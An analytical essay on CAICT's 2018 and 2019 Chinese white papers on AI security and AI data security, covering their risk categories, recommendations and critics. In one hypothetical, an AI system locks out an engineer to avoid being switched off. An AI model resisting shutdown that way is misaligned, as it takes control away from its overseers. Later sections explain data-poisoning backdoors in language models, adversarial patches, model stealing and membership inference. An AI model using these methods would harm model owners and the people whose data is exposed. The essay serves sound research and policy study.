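# CAICT's white papers on AI security (2018) and AI data security (2019)

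## Who wrote the papers, and what "security" means in them

The *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper* (人工智能安全白皮书) of September 2018 and the *Artificial Intelligence Data Security White Paper* (人工智能数据安全白皮书) of August 2019 are policy studies by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank in Beijing. They cover both the dangers of AI and its uses in security work. CAICT's researchers wrote them before ChatGPT, when AI in China mainly meant things like face recognition and recommendation feeds. The researchers focused mostly on dangers that network engineers and internet regulators already knew, such as intrusions, leaked records, harmful content and unrest. They also wanted companies and the authorities to use AI against those dangers, including by detecting malware, reviewing online posts and tracking public opinion.

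### CAICT and its security institute

CAICT answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees China's telecoms and much of its technology industry. It used to be the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, and people in the industry still sometimes used the old name, according to a profile in the *Knowledge Base* (2018) of DigiChina, a project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy. Besides doing research, its staff had by 2018 certified equipment in the national 5G trials, contributed to the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, taken part in the state's security reviews of network products and sat on working groups of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity.

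CAICT claims a larger role for itself in its *产品服务导册* (2021), a brochure of its services. According to the brochure, the academy had taken a leading part in preparing 17 national-level and 112 ministry-level official documents since 2013. It also lists the State Council's AI development plan among the policies that CAICT supported. A brochure for testing and consulting services is not a neutral source, and "support" (支撑) could mean anything from writing a first draft to supplying a few background memos. Even so, a leading part in 129 official documents makes CAICT a regular participant in government policymaking.

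CAICT's security institute (安全研究所) produced both white papers. Its name is on the title page of CAICT's *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), which describes the 2018 paper as the work of "this project team" (本项目组). The same team therefore wrote both, and the 2019 paper can help explain what the team meant in 2018.

CAICT's white papers are advice, and a company could ignore them without breaking the law. The last chapter of the 2019 paper recommends that the legislature pass a Data Security Law and a Personal Information Protection Law, neither of which existed yet, that government departments write detailed rules, and that standards committees set up AI security groups. Any influence the papers had would have had to come through CAICT staff who also drafted policy for ministries, helped write standards and tested products.

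The 2018 paper appeared online on 18 September 2018, according to the bibliography of a Chinese book on the subject, *人工智能安全(精装版)*. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference was under way in Shanghai that day, and He (2018), in *Security paramount in AI field*, reported that experts there had unveiled a "Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development". The shared date is the only evidence that CAICT launched its paper at the conference. He's article does not mention the paper, and the CAICT team did not connect the paper with the initiative when it described the initiative a year later. The paper was not available in English until 21 February 2019, when DigiChina published a translation of the definitions and recommendations.

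### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) describes the trouble this causes engineers and offers a quick test from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Under this test, a problem is one of safety if the system may harm its surroundings, and one of security if something in the surroundings may harm the system. For example, a car has a safety problem if it misjudges the road although no part has failed, and a security problem if a remote attacker can take it over. An attack that disables a train's brakes is both, because it harms the system and then the passengers.

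In May 2026, Zhao, a scholar at Wuhan University, proposed keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security. Chinese speakers know *anbao* from the guarding of people and buildings. The names of existing laws and standards would stay the same. That the proposal was still needed in 2026 suggests that CAICT had no well-established way to distinguish safety from security in Chinese in 2018.

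Translators have rendered *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both. DigiChina's October 2018 profile of CAICT mentions white papers on "AI safety and ethics", but four months later DigiChina put "AI Security" in the title of its translation of the 2018 paper. The translator Jeffrey Ding used "Safety" for a section of another Chinese white paper in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), but "Safety/Security" in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The Shanghai initiative uses *anquan* once in its Chinese name and "Safe and Secure" in its English one.

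Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, also uses the slash wherever the context leaves the meaning open. This is because "AI safety" makes many English readers think of future systems that escape human control, whereas a Chinese official using the same phrase may be thinking of hacked models or politically sensitive posts. Sheehan told the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and party language, that the party's earlier talk of *anquan* in AI had mostly concerned ideology, political stability and content. Alex Colville, in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), warns Western researchers and developers against taking Chinese companies' safety pledges as a sign that the two sides now mean the same thing, since Chinese AI safety standards put political security first.

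"Security" is the better translation in the two CAICT papers because the authors worked in a security institute and framed AI's risks as risks to "cyberspace and national society". The word is still imprecise, since they also counted accidents, including fatal ones that involved no attacker.

### Four kinds of security

The team's 2018 paper makes finer distinctions within *anquan*. In the definitions given in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), AI brings four kinds of risk to cyberspace, and these in turn spread to society and the state. The team's 2019 paper gives a simple example of each.

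Network security (网络安全), usually called "cybersecurity" in English, is the protection of networks, systems and software against intrusion and failure. In AI, it also covers frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build models. Security teams at the Chinese companies 360 and Tencent repeatedly found security flaws in three widely used frameworks, TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, or in the libraries they depend on. An attacker could use such flaws to alter or steal an AI system's data.

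Data security (数据安全) covers leaks of data, tampering with it and training a model on a skewed sample of it. A leak at the Chinese face-recognition company SenseNets (深网视界), reported in February 2019, exposed 6.8 million records on more than 2.5 million people, with identity-card details, face images and GPS positions.

Algorithm security (算法安全) concerns how a model is designed and how it makes decisions, so it covers both defects and reasoning that nobody can inspect. The example is a fatal crash in which a Tesla's automated driving system failed to recognise a white truck against a blue sky. Nobody had attacked the car. By Zhao's test, this is purely a safety problem, which an English reader would hardly expect to find in a paper on "AI security".

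Information security (信息安全) is the term most likely to mislead. In the international standards that Zhao surveys, it means keeping information confidential, intact and available. CAICT's authors used it mainly for the content that circulates online and how AI helps it spread. In this sense, the forged video of Mark Zuckerberg that spread on Facebook in June 2019 was an information security problem because of what viewers might believe, even though no system failed and no secret leaked. CAICT's authors feared that forged clips of political leaders could set off riots. The same concern with content also leads to the removal of whatever the authorities regard as harmful, which neither "safety" nor "security" describes well in everyday English.

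The four overlap. In 2019 the same team placed the framework flaws, the Tesla crash and the forged videos all under data security, since data played some part in each. Both papers built up AI *anquan* from existing fields, an approach CAICT later moved away from. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) calls network and data security "traditional" fields and explains how AI *anquan* differs from them.

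### From the 2017 plan to the 2019 paper

The official starting point was the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. According to CAICT's summary, the plan called for stronger data security and privacy protection and heavier punishment for misusing data. It also called for "deep application" of AI in public security, with automated systems for monitoring and early warning. CAICT's researchers were therefore following the cabinet when they treated AI as both a danger and a security tool in the same paper. In December 2017, MIIT added a three-year action plan that promoted AI for network security.

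The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), another of the ministry's think tanks, posted its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* on 24 January 2018, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper covered technical standards across the whole field of AI and included a section on safety, ethics and privacy. CAICT's paper on AI security followed in September.

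In October 2018 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held a collective study session on AI. CAICT still cited the session in the preface to the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which it published with JD Explore Academy. The phrase commonly linked with the session is that AI must be "secure, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). CAICT adapts this phrase at the start of the 2019 paper's recommendations, where it calls for China to protect the people's interests and national security and to ensure that "AI data" is secure, reliable and controllable. With "data" added, the opening words of the slogan in Chinese spell out the paper's subject, AI data security.

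The wording probably came from the leadership, but the idea was older than the Politburo session. Weeks earlier, the 2018 paper had already called for "secure and controllable" development of sensors, chips and basic algorithms, and linked this to China's dependence on foreign technology. That agrees with Sheehan's view that the leaders' formula had long been more about national security and sovereign control over AI than about the technical safety of the systems.

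The white paper on AI data security came out in August 2019. By October, TC260 had its own white paper on AI security standards.

### Rival institutes and helpful companies

When DigiChina asked outside experts to comment on the 2018 paper, Triolo and Stix wrote in *Online Symposium* that no single Chinese regulator yet had charge of AI, which cut across transport, medicine and online trade. Ministries, standards bodies and newly formed advisory committees were all trying to secure a leading role in governing it. CAICT's responsibilities lay mainly in information and communications technology. CESI had aimed more broadly, but its tradition was in technical standards rather than ethics or safety. Triolo and Stix saw Western governments struggling with the same questions. The large difference they saw was that China had no truly independent civic groups to join the discussion, so the state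 would be part of it by definition.

Their evidence for the rivalry is circumstantial, namely that many bodies published on the same subject within a short time. DigiChina's profile similarly describes the white papers as partly an effort by MIIT to stake a claim, but it comes from the same project and so adds little independent support. CAICT and CESI also both belonged to MIIT, so the rivalry was not simply between ministries. In 2024, however, Sheehan still described several parts of the Chinese state as competing for leadership on AI governance. If the account of rivalry is right, it may help explain why CAICT, a think tank with roots in telecoms, defined AI security broadly enough to include unemployment and military affairs.

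Companies also contributed to this work, though it is hard to tell how much. The last page of the 2019 paper has a note thanking Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, NetEase and two other CAICT units for "strong support". The note does not specify the support, which could have been data, interviews, comments on a draft or product descriptions. CESI had gone further in its *人工智能标准化白皮书* (2018), which lists 30 drafting organisations, including Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, IBM and Intel. Being thanked indicates a weaker tie than being listed as a drafter. It shows that the companies had access to CAICT's authors and helped them, but not that they shaped the conclusions.

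The 2019 paper covers Tencent and Alibaba favourably in its chapter on AI as a security tool, repeating accuracy figures for Tencent's antivirus engine and Alibaba's rumour detector without questioning them. ByteDance and NetEase appear only in the acknowledgements. But the paper also calls for tougher enforcement against companies that collect too much data, and its discussion of data monopolies cites Tencent's dispute with Huawei and one between the courier SF Express and Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm.

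## What the 2018 paper counted as AI security

In DigiChina's translation, CAICT's 2018 definition of AI security has three parts: reducing the risks that immature AI and malicious uses of AI pose to cyberspace and society, promoting the "deep application" of AI in cybersecurity and public safety, and building a management system that keeps AI's development safe and steady. CAICT called these parts risks, applications and management. Management covers laws, standards, monitoring technology, security assessments, trained staff and a "controllable" domestic industry. English readers are more likely to find the applications part strange, because it means that a police force that installs a working face-recognition system contributes to AI security, even if the cameras also create new risks.

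### Six kinds of risk

To the four kinds of cyberspace risk already described, the authors added two more for harm to society and the state.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Network security | Flaws and backdoors in networks and in the frameworks for building models; attacks that make use of AI |
| Data security | Skewed training data, tampering, leaks of private data |
| Algorithm security | Faulty design, defective models, decisions that nobody can explain |
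| Information security | The use of AI to spread information; the content that smart products carry |
| Societal security | Structural unemployment, damage to ethics, injury to people |
| National security | Threats to military security and to the political system, including through public opinion |

Structural unemployment means people lose work because employers no longer need their skills. In China, the security of the political system means the stability of Communist Party rule.

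CAICT also expected trouble in cyberspace to pass more directly into society, the economy and national politics, because AI was becoming part of the "real economy" of factories, transport and finance. If an attacker tampered with the data behind a hospital's diagnostic model, a data security problem could end with patients getting the wrong treatment. If a recommendation feed spread a false rumour about a bank, savers might rush to withdraw their money, which would create a political problem for the government.

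This account fits tampered data and false rumours, but not everything in the last two rows of the table. A factory owner can replace workers with robots without any software flaw, and an army's AI weapons threaten its enemies most when they work properly. CAICT probably began with the dangers that network engineers knew and then added social and military dangers with a different origin. The claim still gave officials a reason to treat almost any technical fault in AI as a possible matter of state security.

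### AI as a security tool

Four of the six applications would look familiar in most countries. Network protection uses AI to detect intrusions and malware and to warn of coming attacks. In data management, AI sorts records by sensitivity, prevents leaks and traces those that happen. "Smart security" shifts the protection of physical places from passive defence towards systems that assess a situation and raise the alarm early. Financial risk control covers credit scoring and helping the government regulate transactions.

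The other two are 信息审查 and 舆情监测 (public opinion monitoring). DigiChina translated 信息审查 as "information censorship", but 审查 can also mean "review" or "vetting", and Chinese officials use it for the security reviews of network products. In DigiChina's translation, AI helps people with the "rapid review" of various forms of expression and of large volumes of harmful content online. "Censorship" sounds more sinister than "review", but both words refer to the same use of the software. "Review" describes the task, and "censorship" describes its usual result in China, where the authorities decide what is harmful. CAICT kept both Chinese terms when it restated the six applications in 2019.

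CAICT wanted AI to be used for monitoring public opinion (舆情监测), in order to strengthen the state's ability to follow opinion online, improve "social governance" and protect national security. The 2018 white paper also listed public opinion as a field in which AI could endanger the political system, because AI could be used to sway it. Elsewhere, the paper called AI "inherently neutral" and blamed malicious use on people.

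### Three test cases

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. If an attacker puts one in a learning framework, every model that developers build with that framework may be exposed. The 2018 white paper explicitly lists this case under network security. The attacker's next steps may fall under other categories. Altering the training data is a data security problem, and a crash in a car that runs on the altered model is a societal one. The categories handle this well, and a regulator can use them to see where to look at each stage.

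The 2018 paper also explicitly includes mass unemployment, under societal security, but it fits the paper's overall definition badly. The definition attributes risk to immature technology and malicious use, whereas AI causes mass unemployment only when it is good enough to replace workers, and their employers need not intend any harm. CAICT evidently thought unemployment too important to leave out.

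The hardest case is a capable system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. For example, a company might tell an AI system to keep a data centre running without interruption, and the system might lock out an engineer who tries to switch it off, because a shutdown would count as an interruption. Nobody has attacked the system and its training data were sound, but the goal the company wrote down differed from what it wanted.

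The data-centre case has no category of its own. The nearest is algorithm security, which covers problems of design and decision-making, since a badly written goal is arguably a design fault. But that category also covers a driving system that fails to see a truck, and the two need different remedies. More examples and better testing should help the driving system, while a more capable data-centre system could be better at keeping the engineer out. CAICT linked AI's own faults to its immaturity "at this stage", which suggests that they should shrink as the technology improves, but the danger in the data-centre case could grow.

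In its recommendation on international research, the 2018 white paper also called for work on the weaknesses of deep learning, such as poor explainability and trouble with unfamiliar conditions, and for a move from "specialized intelligence toward general intelligence". It presented more general AI as part of the remedy for immature AI and did not mention any new dangers that generality might bring.

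One clause in the recommendation on ethics does touch on the missing risk. In it, CAICT called for better "consistency of AI with human values". The same sentence called for countries to avoid an AI arms race and for all of society to share in the prosperity that AI creates. CAICT proposed research institutes and ethical norms for designers, but no way to test whether a system's goals match human values. The sentence resembles the Asilomar Principles, a list that AI researchers drew up in 2017 and that CAICT had cited when introducing its definition. That list has separate principles on value alignment, an arms race in autonomous weapons and shared prosperity. It also includes strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves, which CAICT's sentence leaves out.

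The Shanghai Initiative, which came out in the same month as CAICT's paper and apparently on the same day, did address the worry about runaway machines that CAICT left out. According to He, its signatories, who included people in China's AI industry, called for risk assessment and security oversight of critical processes such as machines' self-improvement and self-replication. They also asked for clear rules on who is responsible when AI causes harm, privacy protection and efforts to prevent military abuse.

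The difference is easy to exaggerate, because the initiative was a pledge and the reports of it do not explain who would carry out the oversight or how. Shen Zhushi, who covered the forum for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* on 20 September 2018, wrote that the signatories could see some of AI's hidden dangers but still had to work out what to do about them. Shen wrote mostly about privacy, opaque algorithms, legal liability and jobs. Shen also distinguished the limited "weak" AI already in use from a future "strong" AI, and noted that nobody could say how long the change would take. CAICT's security institute was advising on products then on sale, which could recognise faces or rank posts but could not scheme against an engineer. That makes the omission understandable, but it does not explain why the 2018 paper recommended general intelligence without discussing its risks.

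### The eight recommendations

CAICT's 2018 white paper on AI security put domestic technology first. It described China's AI industry as an inverted triangle, with many applications resting on a narrow base of basic research. CAICT called for home-grown sensors, chips and algorithms to widen that base and end a "stranglehold" problem, the fear that foreign suppliers could cut China off. It also wanted China to keep importing foreign technology, learn from it and build on it. In the same recommendation, CAICT acknowledged that research on securing AI lagged behind research on applying it, and asked for platforms on which specialists could practise attack and defence.

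The second recommendation is about law and ethics. China's rules on personal data were scattered across many laws, and the 2018 white paper recommended a single Personal Information Protection Law that would draw on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law would define personal information, protect users' right to know, give data processors heavier duties and prevent excessive use of personal data, while leaving AI companies a reasonable supply of it. The paper also called for legislation to settle who is liable when AI causes harm. Shen raised the same problem at the Shanghai forum, where he said that if a machine acting on its software damages someone's property, a court could hold either the owner or the developer responsible.

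The 2018 white paper on AI security recommended that the government adapt its departments to supervise products that fall under more than one of them, and run pilots in recommendation systems, automated driving, service robots and smart homes. It also called for closer oversight of large internet platforms and for the platforms to regulate themselves.

Under the fourth recommendation, research institutes, companies and independent assessors would first write standards for networks, data, algorithms and finished products. They would then collect test samples, build testing tools and open a public platform to test and certify AI products. Shen reported from Shanghai that companies keep their algorithms as trade secrets and that most people could not follow the code if they saw it. Third-party testing could ease this problem, because an outside laboratory could examine a product without publishing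 its code. Shen added that even the programmers sometimes cannot explain a decision, and testing alone would not change that. CAICT had an interest in the recommendation because it sold testing services.

The 2018 paper recommended that AI companies work with cybersecurity firms, which held databases of known flaws and past incidents, and with suppliers to the police and other public security bodies. It also recommended that universities train more AI specialists and that companies recruit or buy teams abroad. To limit unemployment, colleges would cut places in subjects that prepare students for jobs AI can do, and workers would retrain. These unemployment measures were a middle course between two views Shen reported. Some people wanted to slow AI down in labour-intensive industries, at the risk of falling behind other countries. Others thought the job losses were inevitable and wanted to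 use the new wealth to give every citizen a decent income.

In its seventh recommendation, the 2018 white paper calls for joint research, active Chinese participation in international standards bodies, and a regular dialogue on AI between the major governments.

The last recommendation covers public education and what Chinese officials call the guidance of public opinion. When criminals use AI for fraud or to dig up private information, CAICT wanted the government to publicise the causes and teach people to protect themselves. But after accidents with immature products such as automated cars and robots, it wanted the government to steer coverage in the "proper direction", reduce public anxiety and keep a relaxed climate for the industry. Press reports of accidents help the public and engineers find out what went wrong, although calming an overblown panic may be reasonable. None of the eight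 recommendations obliges companies to report accidents.

### How foreign experts read the paper

Apart from Triolo and Stix, who discussed the rivalry between institutions, the contributors to DigiChina's symposium disagreed mainly about how much weight to give the paper's political content. Elsa Kania, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, called CAICT's work on the risks rigorous and sophisticated, but objected that the Chinese government uses some of the paper's terms ideologically. "Harmful" content is a broad category in China, "social governance" often includes coercion, and Kania expected the government to treat even unemployment as a threat to the regime.

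Rui Zhong, of the Wilson Center's Kissinger Institute, went further and thought regulators wanted to curb anything in AI that could disrupt the work of the government or the Party. Zhong expected Party cells inside the big AI companies to check new products, and the authorities to issue detailed content rules for AI.

The 2018 paper supports Kania's argument more firmly than Zhong's. It names the political system as something to protect and lists censorship and opinion monitoring as uses of AI. But the translated definitions and recommendations do not mention the Party, and much of the advice concerns chips, test tools and university places. Zhong relies mostly on what was already known about Xi Jinping's plans for policing and online speech. Those plans are a sensible guide to how officials would use the paper, but weaker evidence of CAICT's priorities.

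Kania also criticised the paper's treatment of military AI, quoting from chapters that DigiChina did not translate. In the passages Kania quoted, the paper warned that AI could create "new-type military strike forces" and that intelligent weapons would make strikes more precise and let commanders control them from farther away. The paper described a new arms race and called for avoiding one. It discussed American and Russian efforts but not the Chinese army's own heavy investment, which Xi had personally encouraged.

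Gregory Allen took the call more seriously in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which he wrote after four trips to China in the second half of 2018. He cited the clause as one of several signs that Chinese officials and experts had begun to worry about an arms race. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior member of China's legislature, had called for cooperation to prevent the threat from AI. Another official told Allen that states might attack more readily if machines did the fighting instead of soldiers.

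Allen also saw that China was pressing ahead. It was exporting armed drones, and an executive at a large Chinese defence company predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Allen did not see this as proof of bad faith, since states have often deplored arms races while taking part in them. He was more suspicious of China's position at the United Nations in April 2018, when it backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have had almost no effect.

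The clause is weak evidence in this dispute. CAICT answered to a civilian ministry and could not commit the army to anything. The 2018 paper lists the phrase among ethical norms for researchers and designers and does not propose arms control. The clause shows that the idea was acceptable in a government think tank, but Kania's point about the missing Chinese programmes still holds.

Maarten Van Horenbeeck, a cybersecurity fellow at the think tank New America, argued that the framework dealt with technical risks China could fix while using more AI, and mostly avoided privacy and individual rights, whose protection might slow growth. It covered the disclosure of private data but not the danger of collecting it on a huge scale, and did not address which uses of AI were acceptable. Van Horenbeeck thought these omissions widened the gap with Europe, where privacy was central to the draft ethics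 guidelines, though privacy had hardly come up at the White House's AI summit in May 2018 either.

This criticism is fair for the risk categories but not for the whole paper, which asked for a privacy law modelled partly on the GDPR and for limits on the excessive use of personal data. Van Horenbeeck's other complaint still holds, because the proposed law would mainly restrain companies, while the paper encouraged the state to watch public opinion and expand AI in policing. None of the eight recommendations names a government use of AI that citizens should be able to refuse.

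Other contributors valued the paper's breadth. Jessica Cussins Newman, of the University of California at Berkeley, thought that the societal category, which worried Kania, could draw attention to dangers that national authorities often neglect but that could destabilise whole regions. Both views can be right, because a government that counts unemployment as a security risk may do more to prevent it but may also treat the unemployed as a threat.

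Justin Sherman, also at New America, used the paper to rebut a common claim in democratic countries that China does not care about the ethics of technology and that safety work elsewhere only helps China pull ahead. Western researchers shared CAICT's worries about skewed data and defective models, and Sherman thought that shared standards on these problems could benefit everyone. A white paper can show that its writers were concerned without showing that practice changed, but that is enough to refute a claim that there was no concern at all. Sherman did not want democratic governments to accept every Chinese proposal. He compared the situation to internet governance, where some international rules let networks connect and others give cover for censorship.

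## What the 2019 paper counted as AI data security

CAICT kept its scheme of risks, applications and management in its August 2019 paper on AI data security. It defined AI data security as dealing with the data risks that AI faces, causes or worsens; using AI to protect data; and building a governance system that keeps AI's development safe and steady. CAICT gave data its own paper for two reasons. Deep learning depends on large amounts of good data, so bad data leads to bad decisions. AI also lets its owners collect more data and learn more from it.

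### Eleven risks

CAICT grouped the risks by the role AI plays in them. AI may be the target, as when someone tampers with its training data. It may be the cause, as when someone uses it to forge a video. Or it may worsen an existing dispute, such as one over who owns a customer's records.

| AI's part | Risk | CAICT's example or concern |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Poisoned training data | A filter that learns to pass malware as harmless |
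| Target | Abnormal inputs | A printed pattern that defeats surveillance cameras; the Tesla crash |
| Target | Recovery of data from models | Copying a model through its public interface |
| Target | Flawed open-source frameworks | Third-party packages that nobody strictly tests or certifies |
| Cause | Over-collection | Smart speakers and wristbands; the SenseNets leak |
| Cause | Bias | Hiring software that put minorities and women at a disadvantage |
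| Cause | Misuse of data | Different prices for different customers; Cambridge Analytica |
| Cause | Automated theft | Software that solves the picture puzzles guarding websites |
| Cause | Deepfakes | The forged Zuckerberg video |
| Aggravator | Disputed ownership | Hotel and courier leaks; companies that hoard data |
| Aggravator | Unlawful cross-border transfer | American platforms; the US CLOUD Act |

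### Poisoning and adversarial examples

CAICT described an attack it called model skewing, in which an attacker adds mislabelled data to a training set to shift the boundary a model learns between categories. For example, a company might train a malware filter on files labelled harmful or harmless. An attacker who can get files into the training set adds malware labelled harmless, and after the next training run the filter classifies that kind of malware as harmless. CAICT also described attacks through user feedback, in which people send a system false reports until it misclassifies its inputs.

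Both types, and the malware example, match Bursztein (2018), *Attacks against machine learning*, a blog post on Google's defences against abuse, though CAICT's passage has no footnote. Bursztein also reported that spammers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. CAICT's own examples, cars that break traffic rules and autonomous weapons tricked into attacking, were hypothetical.

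Later experiments made the worry more serious. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added documents to the training text in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish in response to the phrase, even though the documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Producing gibberish is more a nuisance than a serious threat, but the experiment shows that a bigger training set gives little protection against poisoning.

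Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a trained model err. The attack does not change the training data. CAICT explained that models learn statistical associations rather than causes, so a change that people hardly notice can produce a confident wrong answer. It cited researchers in Belgium who had found that people could use a printed pattern to evade AI video surveillance.

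In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) digitally pasted a square patch of random pixels onto photographs of people, varying its angle, size and brightness. They ran the photographs through YOLOv2, a popular program for finding objects in images, and worked out which changes to the pixels would make the program less sure that anything was there. They then made those changes and repeated the process, without altering the program. With the best patch, YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people it had found without one, compared with 87% when the patch was random noise.

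The attack is weaker than CAICT's summary suggests. The patch was about 40 centimetres square, so a human guard would almost certainly notice it, and the person had to hold it in the right position. Thys and colleagues designed it with full access to one program, and it worked poorly against programs built very differently. They also filmed printed patches, which seemed to work quite well, but the percentages come from digital patches.

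### Can a copied model give back its training data?

CAICT claimed that an attacker who knows nothing about a model can copy it by querying its public interface, and then recover the data used to train and run it. The claim about copying is well founded. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied several common types of model this way in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

The simplest case Tramèr and colleagues studied is logistic regression. The model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability p, which it returns. Anyone can reverse the conversion, because the total equals ln(p / (1 − p)). Each query gives the attacker one linear equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries are enough to solve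 for them all. The researchers needed 41 queries on average.

The solution contains the model's weights but not the records it was trained on. For recovering training data from a model, CAICT cited only *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which is about a different attack. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. The attack works because models often behave differently on records they were trained on, for instance by giving more confident answers.

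To learn what that difference looks like, the attacker trains "shadow" models on similar data to imitate the target. The attacker chose this data, and so knows which records each shadow model was trained on. The attacker collects the shadow models' outputs for records that were and weren't in their training data, and trains another model to tell the two sets of outputs apart. Finally, the attacker runs the patient's file through the real target, and this last model classifies the output to predict whether the file was in the target's training data.

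The attack's success depends heavily on the target model. Against a model that Google's service had trained to sort shoppers into 100 types, about 94% of the records that the attack marked as training data really were. Against a model trained on census records, the figure was 50.3%, about the same as guessing, which would be right half the time. Shokri and colleagues found more leakage from models that did much better on their training data than on new data, although this gap was not the only factor.

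Learning that someone's file was in a training set can do harm by revealing their diagnosis, if a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease. But the attacker already had the file and has not restored any data. Shokri and colleagues distinguished testing for membership from restoring data, and Bursztein's post also treats copying a model and testing for membership as separate attacks.

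CAICT could have found better support in the work of Tramèr and colleagues. They copied a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people, then searched the copy for the image it would most strongly identify as each person. This produced recognisable faces of all 40, but not the original photographs. They also recovered individual handwritten digits from a rare type of model that stores some of its training examples. No commercial service offered that type at the time.

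Researchers have since shown that training text can be recovered verbatim from language models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the first *Harry Potter* book and got back nearly the whole text. They did not need to steal the model, because Meta had published it. Most of the 14 models they tested had not memorised most of the 200 books.

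Membership inference has contributed little to such recoveries. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known attacks. Under ordinary training conditions, the attack did only modestly better than guessing, and its success on a text did not correlate with how easily the text could be extracted. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, had a model propose 20 continuations of a passage from its training data and used membership tests to pick the true one. Most of the tests did about as well as taking the continuation that the model rated most likely, and some did worse. CAICT was right that models can leak their training data, but it combined membership inference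 with extraction, which is a separate attack, and cited membership inference when it should have cited extraction.

### Collection, bias and theft

CAICT bases its argument about over-collection on the kind of data that smart devices gather. Faces, fingerprints, irises, heartbeats and genes are unique to each person and do not change, so people cannot replace them after a leak as they would a password. CAICT gives no source for its figures on the SenseNets leak and does not explain how the data got out. The figures suggest how much data one face-recognition company had stored, but not whether AI had made the leak more likely.

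On bias, CAICT observed that Chinese internet data mostly reflects younger people in richer regions and misses remote areas, the old and the poor. But both of its cases of biased decisions were American. One was hiring software from Kronos, and the other was a credit-scoring system from Zest that marked down immigrants who did not use English fluently.

The evidence for automated theft is mostly warnings from security companies. Darktrace expected ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, to pick the most valuable targets by itself. McAfee described attackers who flood a defence system with false alarms until its operators filter those alarms out, and then launch the real attack.

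The one Chinese case concerns CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. In 2017 police in Zhejiang broke up what CAICT called China's first AI crime. According to CAICT, the hackers' software read picture CAPTCHAs with over 95% accuracy, and their platform provided the service 25.9 billion times in the three months before police shut it down. That total counts solved puzzles, not stolen records, and would average about 3,300 a second. CAICT gave no source and did not describe the puzzles, so readers cannot compare the 95% with the two-thirds success rate it reported for the American company Vicarious on a standard test.

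### From personal data to unrest

According to CAICT, two of the eleven risks start with ordinary data and can end up threatening the stability of the state. The longer sequence starts with profiling. A company combines scattered data on where people go, what they buy and how they behave, predicts their tastes and shows them what they are likely to want. People then see mostly what they already agree with, which CAICT called an "information cocoon" (信息茧房) and English speakers usually call a filter bubble. Groups in society understand each other less, and someone can exploit the same profiles to steer people's politics.

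CAICT supported the beginning of this chain with reports from 2018 that the ride-hailing company Didi and the travel site Ctrip had charged customers different prices according to their profiles. It cited nothing for the middle, neither a study of what people read nor a measure of how far groups had drifted apart. For the end, it relied on Cambridge Analytica, the British firm (CAICT called it American) that used Facebook data to aim political advertisements at voters. CAICT wrote that the firm had influenced the American election and Brexit. The case is good evidence that someone misused the data, and the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over it, but CAICT offered no evidence that the advertisements changed votes. The case also isn't an example of a filter bubble, because a campaign can pay to put its message in front of voters whether or not their feeds have cut them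 off from other views.

The deepfake chain is shorter. Software learns from recordings of a real person and generates false ones, hostile groups publish a forged clip of a political leader as news, the public believes it, and riots follow. CAICT showed that the forgeries existed and were getting cheaper to make. Besides the Zuckerberg clip, it named two Chinese face-swaps that put the actors Xu Jinjiang and Yang Mi into well-known screen roles. It cited no test for its claim that ordinary people "simply cannot" tell real from fake, and it gave no example of a forged video that had caused unrest. Its report that the US House of Representatives was considering a change in the law because of the 2020 election shows only that American legislators shared the fear.

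The technology had only recently become easy to use when CAICT wrote the paper, so the lack of past riots was no reason to ignore the danger. But CAICT stated the documented and imagined steps with equal confidence, which would make it hard for an official to decide where to intervene. For example, labelling forged videos would not stop price discrimination, and banning price discrimination would not change political advertising.

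### Does "data security" still exclude anything?

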